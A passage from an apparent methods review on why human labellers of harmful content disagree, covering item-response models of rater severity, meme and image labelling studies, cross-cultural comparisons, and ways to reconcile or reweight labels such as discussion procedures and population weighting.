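The left-hand side is the log-odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring grades. The term "severity" comes from exam marking, where a severe examiner gives low marks. A labeller with high severity in this model therefore gives low harm ratings, the opposite of what calling someone a severe judge of posts would usually mean.

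Suppose a post has a level of 1 on a scale with the grades 0, 1 and 2. The step from 0 to 1 has a difficulty of −1, and the step from 1 to 2 has a difficulty of 1. For a labeller with a severity of −1, the log-odds are 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for the first step and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for the second. For a labeller with a severity of 1, they are 1 and −1. Converting these to probabilities gives:

| Labeller's severity | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Average |
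|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1% | 27% | 72% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 1.0 |

The first labeller will probably give the post a 2 and the second a 1, although the model assigns it the same level for both. In practice, the analyst knows only the grades, and software estimates the levels, severities and step difficulties that best fit them. Labellers don't all need to rate the same items, but their items must overlap enough to connect them. If labeller A shares some posts with B, and B shares others with C, the model can compare A with C.

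In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) used this model to place 50,070 social media comments on a scale from supportive speech to calls for genocide. They recruited 11,143 online workers in the United States, who each rated 26 comments by answering ten questions about each one, such as how disrespectful or violent it was. The model had an extra term for each question, since people call far more comments disrespectful than genocidal. Six of each worker's comments came from a shared reference set, spread over six levels of expected hatefulness. This ensured that everyone saw a range of comments and helped to connect the workers' ratings.

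The estimated reliability was 94% for both the comments' scores and the workers' severities. That may be slightly too high, because a labeller's answers to similar questions can depend on one another. Scores for insult and disrespect correlated at 0.89, so asking about both may add less information than the model assumes.

Kennedy and colleagues expect two people with very different severities to rate the same comment differently. Their model requires only that each labeller is consistent. Like kappa, though, it can't detect a misreading that everyone shares.

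### A gap that severity cannot explain

A single severity for each person can't account for two groups that disagree in opposite directions on different kinds of posts. In this example, all the posts have the same level, and the figures are each group's average log-odds of giving the higher grade:

| | Posts with hand signs | Other posts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| People from the neighbourhood | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

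The averages are equal, so the groups don't differ in severity. To capture the pattern, the analyst adds a term for each combination of labeller group and kind of post, much like the group × item term in a multilevel model. This term would be +0.5 for outsiders rating hand signs and −0.5 for outsiders rating other posts, with the signs reversed for people from the neighbourhood. In educational testing, this kind of analysis is called differential rater functioning.

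The estimates need careful interpretation. Suppose outsiders gave higher ratings only to posts with hand signs, which made up half the total, and both groups rated the rest identically. The model would attribute half of the gap to a general difference in severity. A negative term would then cancel that difference for the other posts, making the outsiders look lenient about them even though their ratings matched the other group's.

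Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, applied the idea to Kennedy and colleagues' data, defining the kind of post by the group it targeted. They reversed the sign of severity and called it sensitivity, so a more sensitive labeller rates comments as more hateful. They avoided the word "bias" because they didn't think these comments have a single true rating.

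The researchers first estimated each person's sensitivity to comments about Black people and to comments about white people separately. The median Black labeller was more sensitive to comments about Black people than to comments about white people by 0.35 log-odds, which multiplies the odds of choosing the higher grade over the one below by 1.42. A 50% chance of choosing the higher grade would become 59%. The median white labeller leaned very slightly the other way, with a multiplier of 0.97. Labellers varied widely within both groups, and liberals and conservatives also differed significantly.

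We can learn little about individuals from these estimates, because the 4,276 people in the comparison rated, on average, fewer than two comments about white people each. They gave 7,333 such ratings in total, counting all ten answers about a comment as one rating.

The researchers then added terms for every combination of eight racial groups of labellers and eight target groups. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern labellers were all significantly more sensitive to comments about their own group. The evidence is strong for white and Black labellers (p = .0001 and p = .0007), but the results for Asian and Middle Eastern labellers (both about p = .02) would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing eight groups. Latinx labellers showed no significant effect despite a large sample. One sentence in the paper describes Black and white labellers as "more lenient" towards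 comments about their own group, but the paper's figures and conclusions show the opposite.

Sachdeva and colleagues have good evidence of a gap that labellers' general severity can't explain, but not of its cause. Black labellers may have recognised insults that others missed, or everyone may have understood the insults but judged those against their own group more strictly. Labellers also had to identify whom each comment targeted, and they agreed only moderately (alpha between 0.60 and 0.75). Those who disagreed about the target had read the comment differently before the model compared their hatefulness ratings. Asking labellers what a comment meant and whom it was about before they rated it would help with both problems.

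### Finding groups from the labels

The analyst may not know in advance which groups to compare. *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026) uses a multidimensional item response theory (MIRT) model to sort labellers into groups by their labels alone. The model also estimates the number of groups from the data. Each group has its own scale, and each text gets a separate score on every scale.

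They tried it on 3,000 social media comments about immigration in Italy. Ten people labelled every comment as racist or not. The strictest marked 1,575 comments as racist and the most lenient marked 379, and overall agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.389. The model divided the labellers into groups of six and four, whose scales correlated at 0.60. The groups agreed on most comments. The comments they disagreed on contained more political language, often in personal opinions about the news.

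Labellers in the same group could still have very different thresholds. The published estimates imply that, for a comment of average severity on the first group's scale, one member would call it racist about 2% of the time and another about 54%. Sorting people by how often they used the label would have put these two in different groups, even though, according to the model, they ordered the comments similarly.

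It is unclear what the two groups represent. The ten labellers had similar backgrounds, so demographics are unlikely to offer a simple explanation for the split. One group may have noticed coded hostility that the other missed, or the groups may have drawn the line between political opinion and racism differently. Ten people is a small sample, so another team could easily divide in another way. The model also treats every label as a genuine judgment, so habitual careless clicking may look like a point of view in its results. A sensible next step would be to collect baseline readings of the comments where the groups' scores differ most.

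### Use in AI labelling so far

No published trial seems to have given labellers anchoring vignettes, adjusted their ratings and checked whether the results improved. Kennedy and colleagues' reference comments come closest, but workers saw different selections from the set, and the model used all their ratings to estimate severity. Other projects use shared examples for more limited purposes. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six people compared AI responses to coding requests, and 2 of each person's 12 items were shared. Two items might expose a serious misunderstanding but are too few to measure severity well.

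*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that rate text. The researchers had the models answer Kennedy and colleagues' questions, and fixed the comments' scores at the values estimated from human ratings to place the models' severity on the human scale. This relies on the same assumption as vignettes, because a model that misunderstands certain comments could look unusually lenient.

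A scored example can also teach labellers a standard instead of measuring the one they already use. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes showing a language model a scored example to make its later scores more consistent. Many guidelines for human labellers include scored examples for the same reason. To learn how labellers use the scale on their own, a project should collect their ratings of the reference examples before showing them the scores.

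The number of shared examples also matters. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that using human-rated examples to rescale language models' scores was unreliable with fewer than about 40 examples. Human labellers may need fewer or more, but a simple calculation suggests a handful is too few to compare individuals. If a person's ratings vary by about one point for reasons unrelated to severity, their average over six examples has a standard error of 1 / √6, or 0.41 points. The difference between two people then has a standard error of 0.58 points, so even a one-point gap could be chance. Comparing the averages of two groups of 20 people reduces this error to 0.13 points, although the result still depends on which people the project recruited. Adjusting for severity also doesn't make up for missing viewpoints, which need to be addressed through recruitment and population weights.

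Another approach is to use what labellers write about each item. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) used labellers' explanations to convert ratings in four categories into scores from 0 to 100. Agreement between labellers stayed about the same, but the finer scores could separate people who had chosen the same category for different reasons. Shared examples can't do this, because they show how someone uses the scale in general, not what they saw in a particular item. To count as baseline readings, though, the explanations would have to come before the ratings.

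## What changes when the content is an image or a meme?

In a baseline reading of a text, the labeller can quote the words that mattered. With a photograph, they first have to decide which visible details are worth mentioning. They may also infer things that the picture doesn't show, such as how much someone earns. If there is a caption, they combine it with the picture into a meaning that neither has alone. The Chicago labellers disagreed most about tweets with hand gestures or handguns, but they saw text and image together, so we can't tell from their labels whether they disagreed about the picture, the caption or the combination.

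### Reading the picture and the caption separately

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) introduced a set of 10,000 memes to test whether AI models could combine text and images. One example is the caption "love the way you smell today" on a picture of a skunk. The caption is friendly and the picture is harmless, but together they make an insult. For each hateful meme, labellers looked for a new picture or a new caption that would make it harmless. In this example, they could replace the skunk with roses or change the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell".

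Swapping the picture or the caption tests whether either part is hateful by itself. If changing only the picture changes whether the meme is hateful, the caption wasn't hateful by itself. If no new caption makes the meme harmless, the picture is hateful by itself. In memes where just one part was hateful on its own, it was nearly always the text.

The labellers had four hours of training and rated each meme as definitely hateful, definitely not hateful or unsure. Their kappa was 0.68. The work took an average of 27 minutes per finished meme, or about 4,500 hours in all. A separate set of trained labellers later matched 84.7% of the final test labels. The best model in 2020 matched 69.5%, and a model given only the text matched 62.8%.

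None of these labellers wrote down what a meme meant. For licensing reasons, they also rebuilt every meme on a stock photograph that was supposed to preserve the original meaning, but they could preserve only the meaning they had noticed. An outsider rebuilding the hand sign photograph might choose a photograph of a man making a threatening gesture, and the sense of mourning would be lost before anyone rated the meme.

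Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, went further and gave separate labels to the text, the image and the pair. These are the results for 1,172 test items:

| Text and image separately | Together | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| Both harmless | Harmless | 31% |
| Both harmless | Hateful | 8% |
| One hateful | Harmless | 25% |
| Both hateful | Harmless | 6% |
| One or both hateful | Hateful | 31% |

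In 39% of the items, the combined label differs from the one you would get by calling an image-caption pair hateful whenever either part is hateful. This percentage doesn't show how often such cases occur on social media, because language models wrote many of the captions specifically to produce them.

AI models also supplied the separate labels for text and image, with explanations, and the human labellers saw these before judging the pair. The researchers then removed 2,593 items that failed a consensus filter, and another 276 on which the human consensus differed from the caption-writing model's target meaning. Agreement rose from 0.59 to 0.94, but anyone studying how people read memes differently would want to keep the removed items.

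People could supply all three readings themselves. For the hand sign, they might look like this:

| | Caption alone | Photograph alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | He misses a friend | He is showing a gang sign | He is mocking a dead rival |
| Neighbour | He misses a friend | He is remembering someone who was shot | He is grieving for a friend |

The two labellers agree about the caption and first disagree about the photograph, so somebody should explain the sign to the outsider. If they had agreed about each part and disagreed only about the combination, the question would have been whether the caption was sincere.

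Someone who has seen a whole meme can no longer judge the caption or the image as if they hadn't seen the other. A project could show the caption, the image and the whole meme to different people, or have everyone start with one part, chosen at random, before seeing both. The second option needs fewer people, but only the reading of the first part is unaffected by the other. If five people from each of two groups read each of the three versions, 100 memes would take 3,000 short notes, so the method suits disputed items better than whole datasets. Another useful check would be to put the same caption on a photograph of the young man with his hands in his pockets. If outsiders no longer see mockery, the gesture was what made them see it.

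### What people infer from a face

In *Social Cues, Social Biases*, Otterbacher (2018) asked online workers in the United States to describe in their own words a photograph of a bartender, firefighter or police officer. The 12 photographs, one for each combination of profession, gender and race (black or white), all showed people smiling and in uniform. The analysis covered 1,260 descriptions by white native English speakers.

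Some workers described only visible details, such as a firefighter's hose and gloves. Others described character, calling a bartender "lively, and lots of fun to be around". Research in social psychology predicts that people use more general, interpretive language for someone who fits their expectations and more concrete detail for someone who doesn't. The difference matters because a description of character sounds more permanent than a description of visible details.

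Descriptions of white bartenders contained more strongly subjective words than descriptions of black bartenders, and this difference accounted for about 6% of the variation. Descriptions of firefighters and police officers showed no such difference. Three of the 63 tests on these descriptions were significant at the usual threshold, about as many as chance would produce, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the bartender result (p < .001). That result also rests on only two photographs of white bartenders and two of black bartenders, so one person's livelier expression could have contributed to it.

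Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks*, asked for the inference directly. They recruited 98 people, 14 from each of seven ethnic groups, to look at portraits of people who had reported their own ethnicity and sex. Each labeller saw 14 portraits, rated qualities such as warmth and competence, and estimated income on a sliding scale from "low" to "high". The study measures effects with partial eta squared:

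partial eta squared = variation due to the effect / (variation due to the effect + unexplained variation)

This is above zero even when nothing is going on, so the third column gives the average value that chance alone would produce.

| Effect on estimated income | Partial eta squared | Expected from chance | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller's ethnicity | 0.14 | 0.07 | .04 |
| Ethnicity of the person in the portrait | 0.27 | 0.01 | < .001 |
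| Sex of the person in the portrait | 0.17 | 0.01 | < .001 |
| Combination of the two ethnicities | 0.08 | 0.07 | .21 |

The last row shows how much the groups differed in their reading of particular faces, and the difference is barely above chance. Labellers from some groups gave higher estimates overall, perhaps because the scale had no currency on it and they interpreted it differently. But the groups seem to have largely agreed on which faces looked rich. Recruiting more diverse labellers wouldn't remove a stereotype that every group holds, as Haliburton and colleagues also point out. With only 14 labellers per group, though, the study could have missed a modest difference in how the groups read faces.

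The researchers then tried a task with no obvious connection to stereotypes. They had 210 workers, 30 from each ethnic group, draw boxes around the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in ten street photographs. They scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the reference box by the total area the two covered. Accuracy differed by ethnicity (partial eta squared of 0.08, against 0.03 expected from chance), but not significantly by sex. The groups may also have differed in country, equipment or experience, which the analysis doesn't account for, so this is weak evidence that people of different ethnicities see a street differently.

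### Homes described by people and by software

*Perception of Visual Content* (Pratama, Fan and Demartini, 2025) compared human and machine descriptions of 1,886 photographs from Dollar Street, a collection that shows homes and daily activities at different income levels around the world. Three online workers each typed five to ten tags for every photograph. BLIP, a captioning model from 2022, wrote a sentence about each one, and an object detector listed the objects it found.

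The researchers converted the descriptions into vectors and measured how closely these pointed in the same direction, with 1 meaning identical. Captions scored 0.69 on average against human tags, and the object lists scored about 0.5 against either. The researchers give no score for how closely one person's tags matched another's, so it is hard to judge whether 0.69 is high. Two descriptions can also be very similar but differ in the one word that matters, such as "waving" instead of "threatening".

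All three kinds of description matched one another more closely for European photographs. Pratama and colleagues suspect that both people and models are more familiar with Western homes. If so, a close match between a model's caption and a human description could mean that the model and the person share a blind spot.

They also tested how well software could guess a home's region and income from each kind of description. Captions predicted region better than human tags did (F1 of 0.41 compared with 0.35, with four equally common regions). The best combination for predicting income, captions plus object lists, reduced the typical error by only 1.4% compared with human tags alone. Human tags alone gave the best income estimates for Asia, while captions plus object lists did best for Europe.

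A description that makes the continent easier to guess isn't necessarily more accurate or less biased, since a stereotyped one could do the same. The comparison also slightly favoured the models. The researchers first dropped 244 of the original 3,041 photographs because the software couldn't produce a caption or a sufficiently confident list of objects, though people might have described those photographs without trouble.

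### The same memes in five countries

For *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2025) translated 300 English memes into four other languages. At least five people in each of five countries then labelled every meme, in their own language, as hate speech or not. One caption reads "just in time for new year in cologne". Only the German labellers considered that meme hateful. On New Year's Eve 2015, about 1,200 people in Cologne were victims of reported crimes, nearly half of them sexual offences, which set off a bitter argument about refugees. A labeller who didn't know about these crimes would think the meme was about a trip to Germany.

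On average, the majority labels of two countries matched for 74% of memes, while those of random groups drawn from all five countries matched for 79%. Agreement was highest between the United States and Germany (78%) and lowest between the United States and India (67%). The United States and China agreed on only 42% of memes about transgender people, though that was one of 15 topics and probably covered about 20 memes.

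American labellers called 51% of the memes hateful and Indian labellers 60%, and the two countries disagreed on about 99 memes. Only the Indian majority found hate in about 63 of these, and only the American majority in about 36. Random groups disagreed on about 63 memes, or about 32 in each direction if the disagreements split evenly. Subtracting those leaves roughly 31 extra memes that only the Indian labellers found hateful and 4 that only the Americans did. This rough estimate suggests that the Indian labellers applied a stricter standard or noticed meanings that the Americans missed.

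To find out why the countries disagreed, Bui and colleagues asked seven bilingual people with ties to both. About 54% of their explanations concerned sensitivity towards minorities or social norms, which suggests different standards. Another 31% concerned history, politics or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries, which suggests different readings. Translation errors made up about 5%, and the rest were ambiguous. The seven were explaining other people's votes, so the original labellers might have given different reasons.

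For *Pluralis v0.1*, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) had teams in six Asia-Pacific locales use local knowledge to write questions for AI models that depend on a picture, instead of translating one set of items for everyone. "Should I gift this?" with a photograph of a clock seems innocent, but in Chinese the phrase for giving a clock sounds like one for attending a funeral. Packing an e-cigarette is unremarkable in many countries but illegal in Singapore. The same text could appear in several locales with different pictures, but fewer than 1% of the text-and-image pairs appeared in more than one locale.

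The teams explained why each pair was sensitive, and local raters then judged whether AI models' answers were safe and culturally appropriate. The data can't show how people in Seoul and Dhaka would each read the clock, because the raters judged the answers rather than the pairs, and different locales mostly had different pairs. The 300 translated memes are better for that comparison, but they contain less local material because they came from a mostly English-language website.

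Agreement among the raters also varied, perhaps for reasons that have little to do with culture. Alpha was above 0.9 in Bangladesh and Singapore but between 0.35 and 0.65 in Taiwan, Pakistan and India. In Korea it was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones. A commercial supplier's raters handled the English prompts, while nine of the project's own researchers handled the Korean ones, so the difference could come from the raters as easily as from the language. Near-perfect agreement on questions about taste and taboo is also worth checking for collusion.

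### Similar label rates, different agreement

Groups within one country can differ too. In *MAMITA*, Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues had five experts and 231 volunteers label 1,880 Italian memes for misogyny. By majority vote, the experts labelled 57.7% of the memes misogynous and the volunteers 58.8%. The paper doesn't report how often the two groups chose the same memes.

The experts agreed with each other much more than the volunteers did, with a kappa of 0.75 compared with an alpha of 0.43. The experts were unanimous on 81% of the memes and the volunteers on 43%, but this comparison is unfair because each meme was labelled by three experts and between four and ten volunteers. If every labeller independently had a 90% chance of giving the usual answer, three people would be unanimous 73% of the time and seven people only 48%. At least one volunteer saw body shaming in 22% of misogynous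 memes and at least one expert in 9%, but this difference also means little because more volunteers than experts labelled each meme.

Women rated the misogyny they found in the memes as more intense than men did (5.07 compared with 4.29 on average). The published test treats every rating as independent, although each volunteer gave about 20. If differences in how severely individual volunteers rate accounted for a quarter of the variation, the test statistic would fall from 14 to about 6, which is still clear evidence of a difference between women and men. We don't know whether the women saw more hostile meanings in the memes or judged the same meanings more harshly, because nobody recorded the meanings they saw.

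Most of these studies have that problem:

| Study | What people recorded | Does it contain human readings? |
|---|---|---|
| Kiela and colleagues | A rating of hatefulness | No, although the swaps show which part mattered |
| Sun and colleagues | A label for text and image together | No, because models wrote the explanations |
| Otterbacher | A description in the worker's own words | Yes |
| Haliburton and colleagues | Ratings of people, and boxes around objects | No, only the inferences people drew |
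| Pratama and colleagues | Five to ten tags | Yes, but very short ones |
| Bui and colleagues | Hateful, not hateful or "I don't know" | Only later explanations by other people |
| Parrish and colleagues | Judgments of AI models' answers | Only the question writers' intended meanings |
| Fersini and colleagues | Misogynous or not, with type and intensity | No |

### Can a model's caption replace a baseline reading?

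Captions can't replace baseline readings, even though they are easy to generate and current models write far better ones than BLIP did. A baseline reading records what a particular labeller thought, which even a perfect caption can't do. If a model describes the photograph as "a young man making a hand gesture", both the outsider and the neighbour will accept the caption, and it won't show that they disagree about what the gesture means. If the model writes "a young man showing a gang sign", the caption presents one of their two interpretations as a description.

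A model's answers may also reflect one country's views more than others'. Bui and colleagues tested five models from 2024 in 50 combinations of model, meme language and input. In 42 of them, the answers matched the American labels best. For English memes, GPT-4o matched the American labels 75.8% of the time and the Indian ones 63.1%. The gap remained when the question and the memes were in Hindi, and naming the country in the question generally made the match slightly worse. American labellers also agreed most among themselves, which makes their majority easier to match, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

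A model's reading can also depend heavily on the question. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5 on items whose combined meaning was the opposite of what the parts suggested. It classified about 69% correctly when choosing among six categories (five kinds of hate and "not hateful"), but only about 25% when choosing between "hateful" and "not hateful". Scoring the six-category answers as simply "hateful" or "not hateful" could only have raised the first figure, so the difference must come from how the researchers posed the task. Newer models may be more consistent, but a project should test this before relying on their readings.

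Captions are more useful for comparison. If several labellers mention a detail that the caption leaves out, interpreting the photograph may require local knowledge, and it may be worth showing to an expert.

### Would showing a caption steer the labeller?

Otterbacher has the most direct evidence that it would. Before describing a photograph, some workers saw three "popular tags" beside it, which were always "smile", "strong" and "clever" and which the study had made up. With the tags on screen, 14 of the 63 tests were significant, compared with 3 without them. Workers who saw the tags used more subjective words for male bartenders and firefighters than for female ones, and the white men among these workers used more subjective words for other white men than for anyone else.

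If workers had simply copied the style of the tags, subjective words should have increased about equally for everyone in the photographs. A livelier expression can't explain the change either, because the photographs were the same in both conditions. However, the study analysed the conditions separately and didn't test whether the difference between them was significant. It also used three tags rather than a caption, though a caption would give labellers even more to repeat.

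Sun and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the model-written hints in their project. The same labellers judged 500 new items without hints, and their agreement with each other hardly changed (0.57 compared with 0.59). This is some evidence against a strong effect, because hints that pulled everyone strongly towards the model's answer should have made agreement noticeably higher. But hints can change labels without changing agreement. If two labellers follow a model's advice and both remove the same ten memes from their "hateful" lists and add the same ten others, their kappa stays exactly the same, although each has changed 20 labels.

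A better test would use the same images throughout, show captions to a random half of the labellers, and make some of the captions wrong. Researchers could then count how often the labellers who saw captions repeated a caption's mistake that the other half didn't make. Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to collect each labeller's own reading first. The project can then show the caption, which may help people who missed a small detail, and keep both answers.

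## How should labels be reconciled or adjusted once readings diverge?

The remedy depends on why the labels differ. Someone can explain a hand sign to labellers who don't know it, and an adjustment for severity may be enough if one group rates everything higher. But if people understand both the post and the rule and still disagree, the people running the project have to decide whose judgment to use or keep more than one label. The wrong remedy can hide the problem. Giving a group more weight doesn't correct its misreading of a word, and discussing a matter of taste may lead to agreement without anyone having learned anything.

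### Giving labellers more context

African American English (AAE) is a dialect used by many African Americans and some other people. In two widely used datasets, tweets in AAE were more likely than others to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive". In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on one of these datasets. It wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of the inoffensive tweets in English more typical of white users.

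They then tested whether context would change the labels themselves. Online workers judged 1,351 tweets, saying whether each was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. One set of workers saw only the tweet. Another set also saw its likely dialect, with instructions to treat this as a clue to the author's race. The researchers encouraged a third set to consider the author's likely race directly. These are the answers for AAE tweets:

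| What workers saw | Could offend anyone: yes | Maybe | No | Offensive to me: yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% | 18.0% |

Both prompts made workers significantly less likely to think that a tweet could offend someone. Only the race prompt significantly changed how offensive the workers themselves found the tweets.

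There are at least two explanations for the lower ratings after the dialect prompt. Workers who learn that a greeting is ordinary in the author's dialect may read it differently. Others may read the tweet exactly as before but choose a milder label because they don't want to seem prejudiced. Sap and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility, and 75% of their workers were white. Collecting a baseline reading before the prompt and another after it would help to separate the two explanations. It would also be useful to know whether the same prompt lowers ratings for tweets in other dialects.

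About a third of the answers were still "yes" with either prompt, but some later researchers read more into the result than it supports. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) assumes that the original labels were incorrect, on the grounds that people don't mark such comments as abusive once they know the dialect and race. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) concludes more modestly that part of the problem lies in the labelling and not in the text. It also cites research in which people with more racist beliefs were more likely to call AAE toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. Context alone probably won't change those labels, and reminding people of their biases may make some of them overcorrect.

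Context can also be wrong. Software guessed the dialect of these tweets from their words, and the workers then guessed the author's race from the dialect. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* argues against predicting authors' identities to improve moderation, because this would support surveillance. Explaining what an expression means in a dialect is safer, because the explanation can be right regardless of who wrote the tweet.

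### Discussing the disagreement

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) designed a discussion procedure for online workers and tested it with 316 people. The workers judged whether product reviews were sarcastic, or whether a sentence stated that someone had lived or died in a certain place.

1. Each worker labels ten texts alone and highlights the evidence.
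2. Software forms groups of three in which one person disagrees with the other two. Under pseudonyms, they each give at least one reason in a text chat.
3. They return for a second round of comments. Each person then privately chooses a label again or marks the case "irresolvable".
4. Only then do they see one another's final choices.

Workers with few disagreements got other texts to label during the discussions, so nobody could save time by guessing what the majority would say.

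The researchers conclude that discussion can make answers more accurate. This is encouraging for questions with a known answer, but the two comparison groups, which reconsidered their labels without discussion, had only 26 and 24 people.

They also examined when groups reached agreement. If everyone in a group blamed the disagreement on the case being subjective, the odds of agreement were about 0.12 times those of a group in which nobody did. If everyone blamed a fuzzy definition, the multiplier was about 0.23. These results may not show that discussion works better on facts than on matters of taste, because the workers gave their reasons after the discussion. A group that had failed to agree may have decided for that reason that the case must be subjective.

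Groups were also more likely to agree if one person wrote much more than another. That person may have known more or been more persistent. The payment rules gave dissenters another reason to yield, because workers would earn a 50-cent bonus only if the whole group chose the expert's answer.

Even a genuine change of mind after a discussion may have little to do with the discussion. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), AI judges assessed 280 candidate answers and then reconsidered their verdicts. They were unanimous on 43.2% of the answers at first and on about 94% after a full round of debate, but unanimity also rose to 83.6% when each judge reconsidered alone. Seeing the other judges' reasons and verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 percentage points more than seeing their verdicts alone. When the judges saw random verdicts instead, 89.5% of their changes were towards the verdict shown.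 People may behave differently, but any test of discussion among labellers should include a sizeable group whose members reconsider their labels alone.

Conformity is hard to recognise from the labels alone. In *Collab* (2026), people marking signs of fakery in videos could see the labels others had added. The labels became more specific over time, which the researchers interpret as constructive consensus rather than conformity. But people can copy a specific label as easily as a vague one. The researchers recommend a stricter test in which people label alone before seeing anyone else's work.

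*On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) describes a much faster procedure. Each labeller reviewed the majority label for every sample and flagged any they disagreed with, and the group discussed only the flagged samples and those with no majority. However, a labeller who sees that everyone else chose "not toxic" may decide not to object.

One way to limit group pressure is to have some people discuss the cases and others label them. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), groups of two or three online workers discussed their disagreements and wrote guidelines for future labellers. This produced five new guidelines for a toxicity task. The later labellers could use these guidelines without facing the people who had argued for them.

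Better guidelines can raise agreement substantially. The labellers in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Agreement was barely above chance at first (alpha 0.018). It improved when the researchers required labellers to write out the premises and conclusion they saw, and rose more sharply when they narrowed the range of topics, reaching 0.454 by the third set of texts. Practice and easier texts may have helped too. The written reconstructions also let the researchers see which argument each labeller had found.

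### Who counts as an expert?

In the Chicago project, a domain expert or senior researcher settled disagreements between students. That is harder if the experts disagree with one another.

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* examined such disagreements over reclaimed slurs, which some members of the targeted group use to express pride or friendship. Twenty-one people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities labelled 100 posts for each of three slurs, the n-word, an anti-gay slur and the b-word. Overall alpha was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.21 for the b-word. The highest alpha on any single question was only 0.33, for whether the b-word was derogatory.

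Some of these labellers had read the posts differently. One post said that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One labeller thought this referred to Beyoncé, who released an album called *Lemonade*, while another found the post nonsensical. Other disagreements were about who could reclaim a word. A trans interviewee did not use the anti-gay slur because they thought it belonged to gay men.

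The study included no outsiders, so it doesn't show whether insiders are better at interpreting the posts. The labellers had no training, and some found it hard to distinguish the two kinds of reclamation on the form. The study recruited them through networks for people who work in AI, so they aren't a cross-section of their communities. But if 21 people with similar professional interests disagree this much, it would be unwise to treat one person's labels as the view of a whole community.

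Insiders don't always see more harm than outsiders do. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared people's toxicity ratings for content about their own group with outsiders' ratings. Outsiders gave lower ratings than insiders for content about Asian people, which the paper calls "missed harm", and higher ratings for content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, which it calls "amplified harm". These terms are accurate only if the insiders were right, which is easier to defend for the meaning of a phrase than for how much it should upset people.

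A project should therefore choose experts for what they know about the question. Someone familiar with British slang can settle whether a post is about cigarettes, but a project has to ask quite a few gay men whether a joke that uses the slur is acceptable to them, because no single man can settle that for the rest.

### Changing the weight of each group

Asking more people helps only if the right people answer. If one group supplies too many of the labels, a project can weight them to match the population it cares about, as pollsters do:

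weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the labellers

Suppose eight labellers from group A and two from group B judge a post. Two people from group A and both people from group B call it offensive, so the raw share is 4 out of 10, or 40%. If the two groups are equally common in the target population, each label from group A gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each label from group B gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The weighted share is then:

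(2 × 0.625 + 2 × 2.5) / (8 × 0.625 + 2 × 2.5) = 6.25 / 10 = 62.5%

The majority has flipped from "not offensive" to "offensive". The price is a less certain estimate, because two people now count for half of the result. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted labels that would be about as informative:

effective sample = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights = 100 / 15.625 = 6.4

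Weighting reduces the effective sample size from ten labels to about 6.4. If one of the two people from group B had clicked the wrong button, the weighted share would be 37.5% and the majority would flip back.

The choice of target population matters just as much, because whoever chooses the population is in effect choosing the label. With these labels, the weighted majority is "offensive" only if group B makes up more than a third of the population. A platform whose users are one-fifth group B would get the original 40%, which is short of a majority.

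Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, turned this kind of weighting into a simple way to prepare training data. PAIR stands for Population-Aligned Instance Replication. It copies labels instead of attaching weights to them:

1. Calculate the weights.
2. Multiply them all by the same number so that they are close to whole numbers. In the example, multiplying by 1.6 gives 1 for group A and 4 for group B.
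3. Round each weight and include that many copies of the label. The eight labels from group A stay as they are, and each of the two from group B appears four times.

The post now has 16 labels, 10 of which are "offensive", which is again 62.5%.

The researchers tested PAIR with two equally common types of simulated labeller, starting from the real labels for 3,000 tweets in the experiment on screen layouts. The lenient type was 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than the original labellers to call a tweet offensive, and the strict type was 5 to 30 points more likely. A balanced dataset had six labels of each type for every tweet. An unbalanced one had six lenient labels and three strict ones, and PAIR copied the three strict labels.

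For offensive language, the copies largely restored the models' calibration, which is how closely a predicted probability matches the share of people who would give the label. Models trained on unbalanced data became less calibrated as the two types moved further apart, while those trained on PAIR's data stayed close to those trained on balanced data. F1 scores hardly differed, which makes sense because F1 depends only on the final yes or no, and moving a prediction from 70% to 80% doesn't change that.

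The results for hate speech, which made up only 16.7% of the labels, were unclear. PAIR did not improve calibration or F1, and, over much of the range, models trained on unbalanced data were better calibrated than those trained on balanced data. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the label's rarity and the simulation's design.

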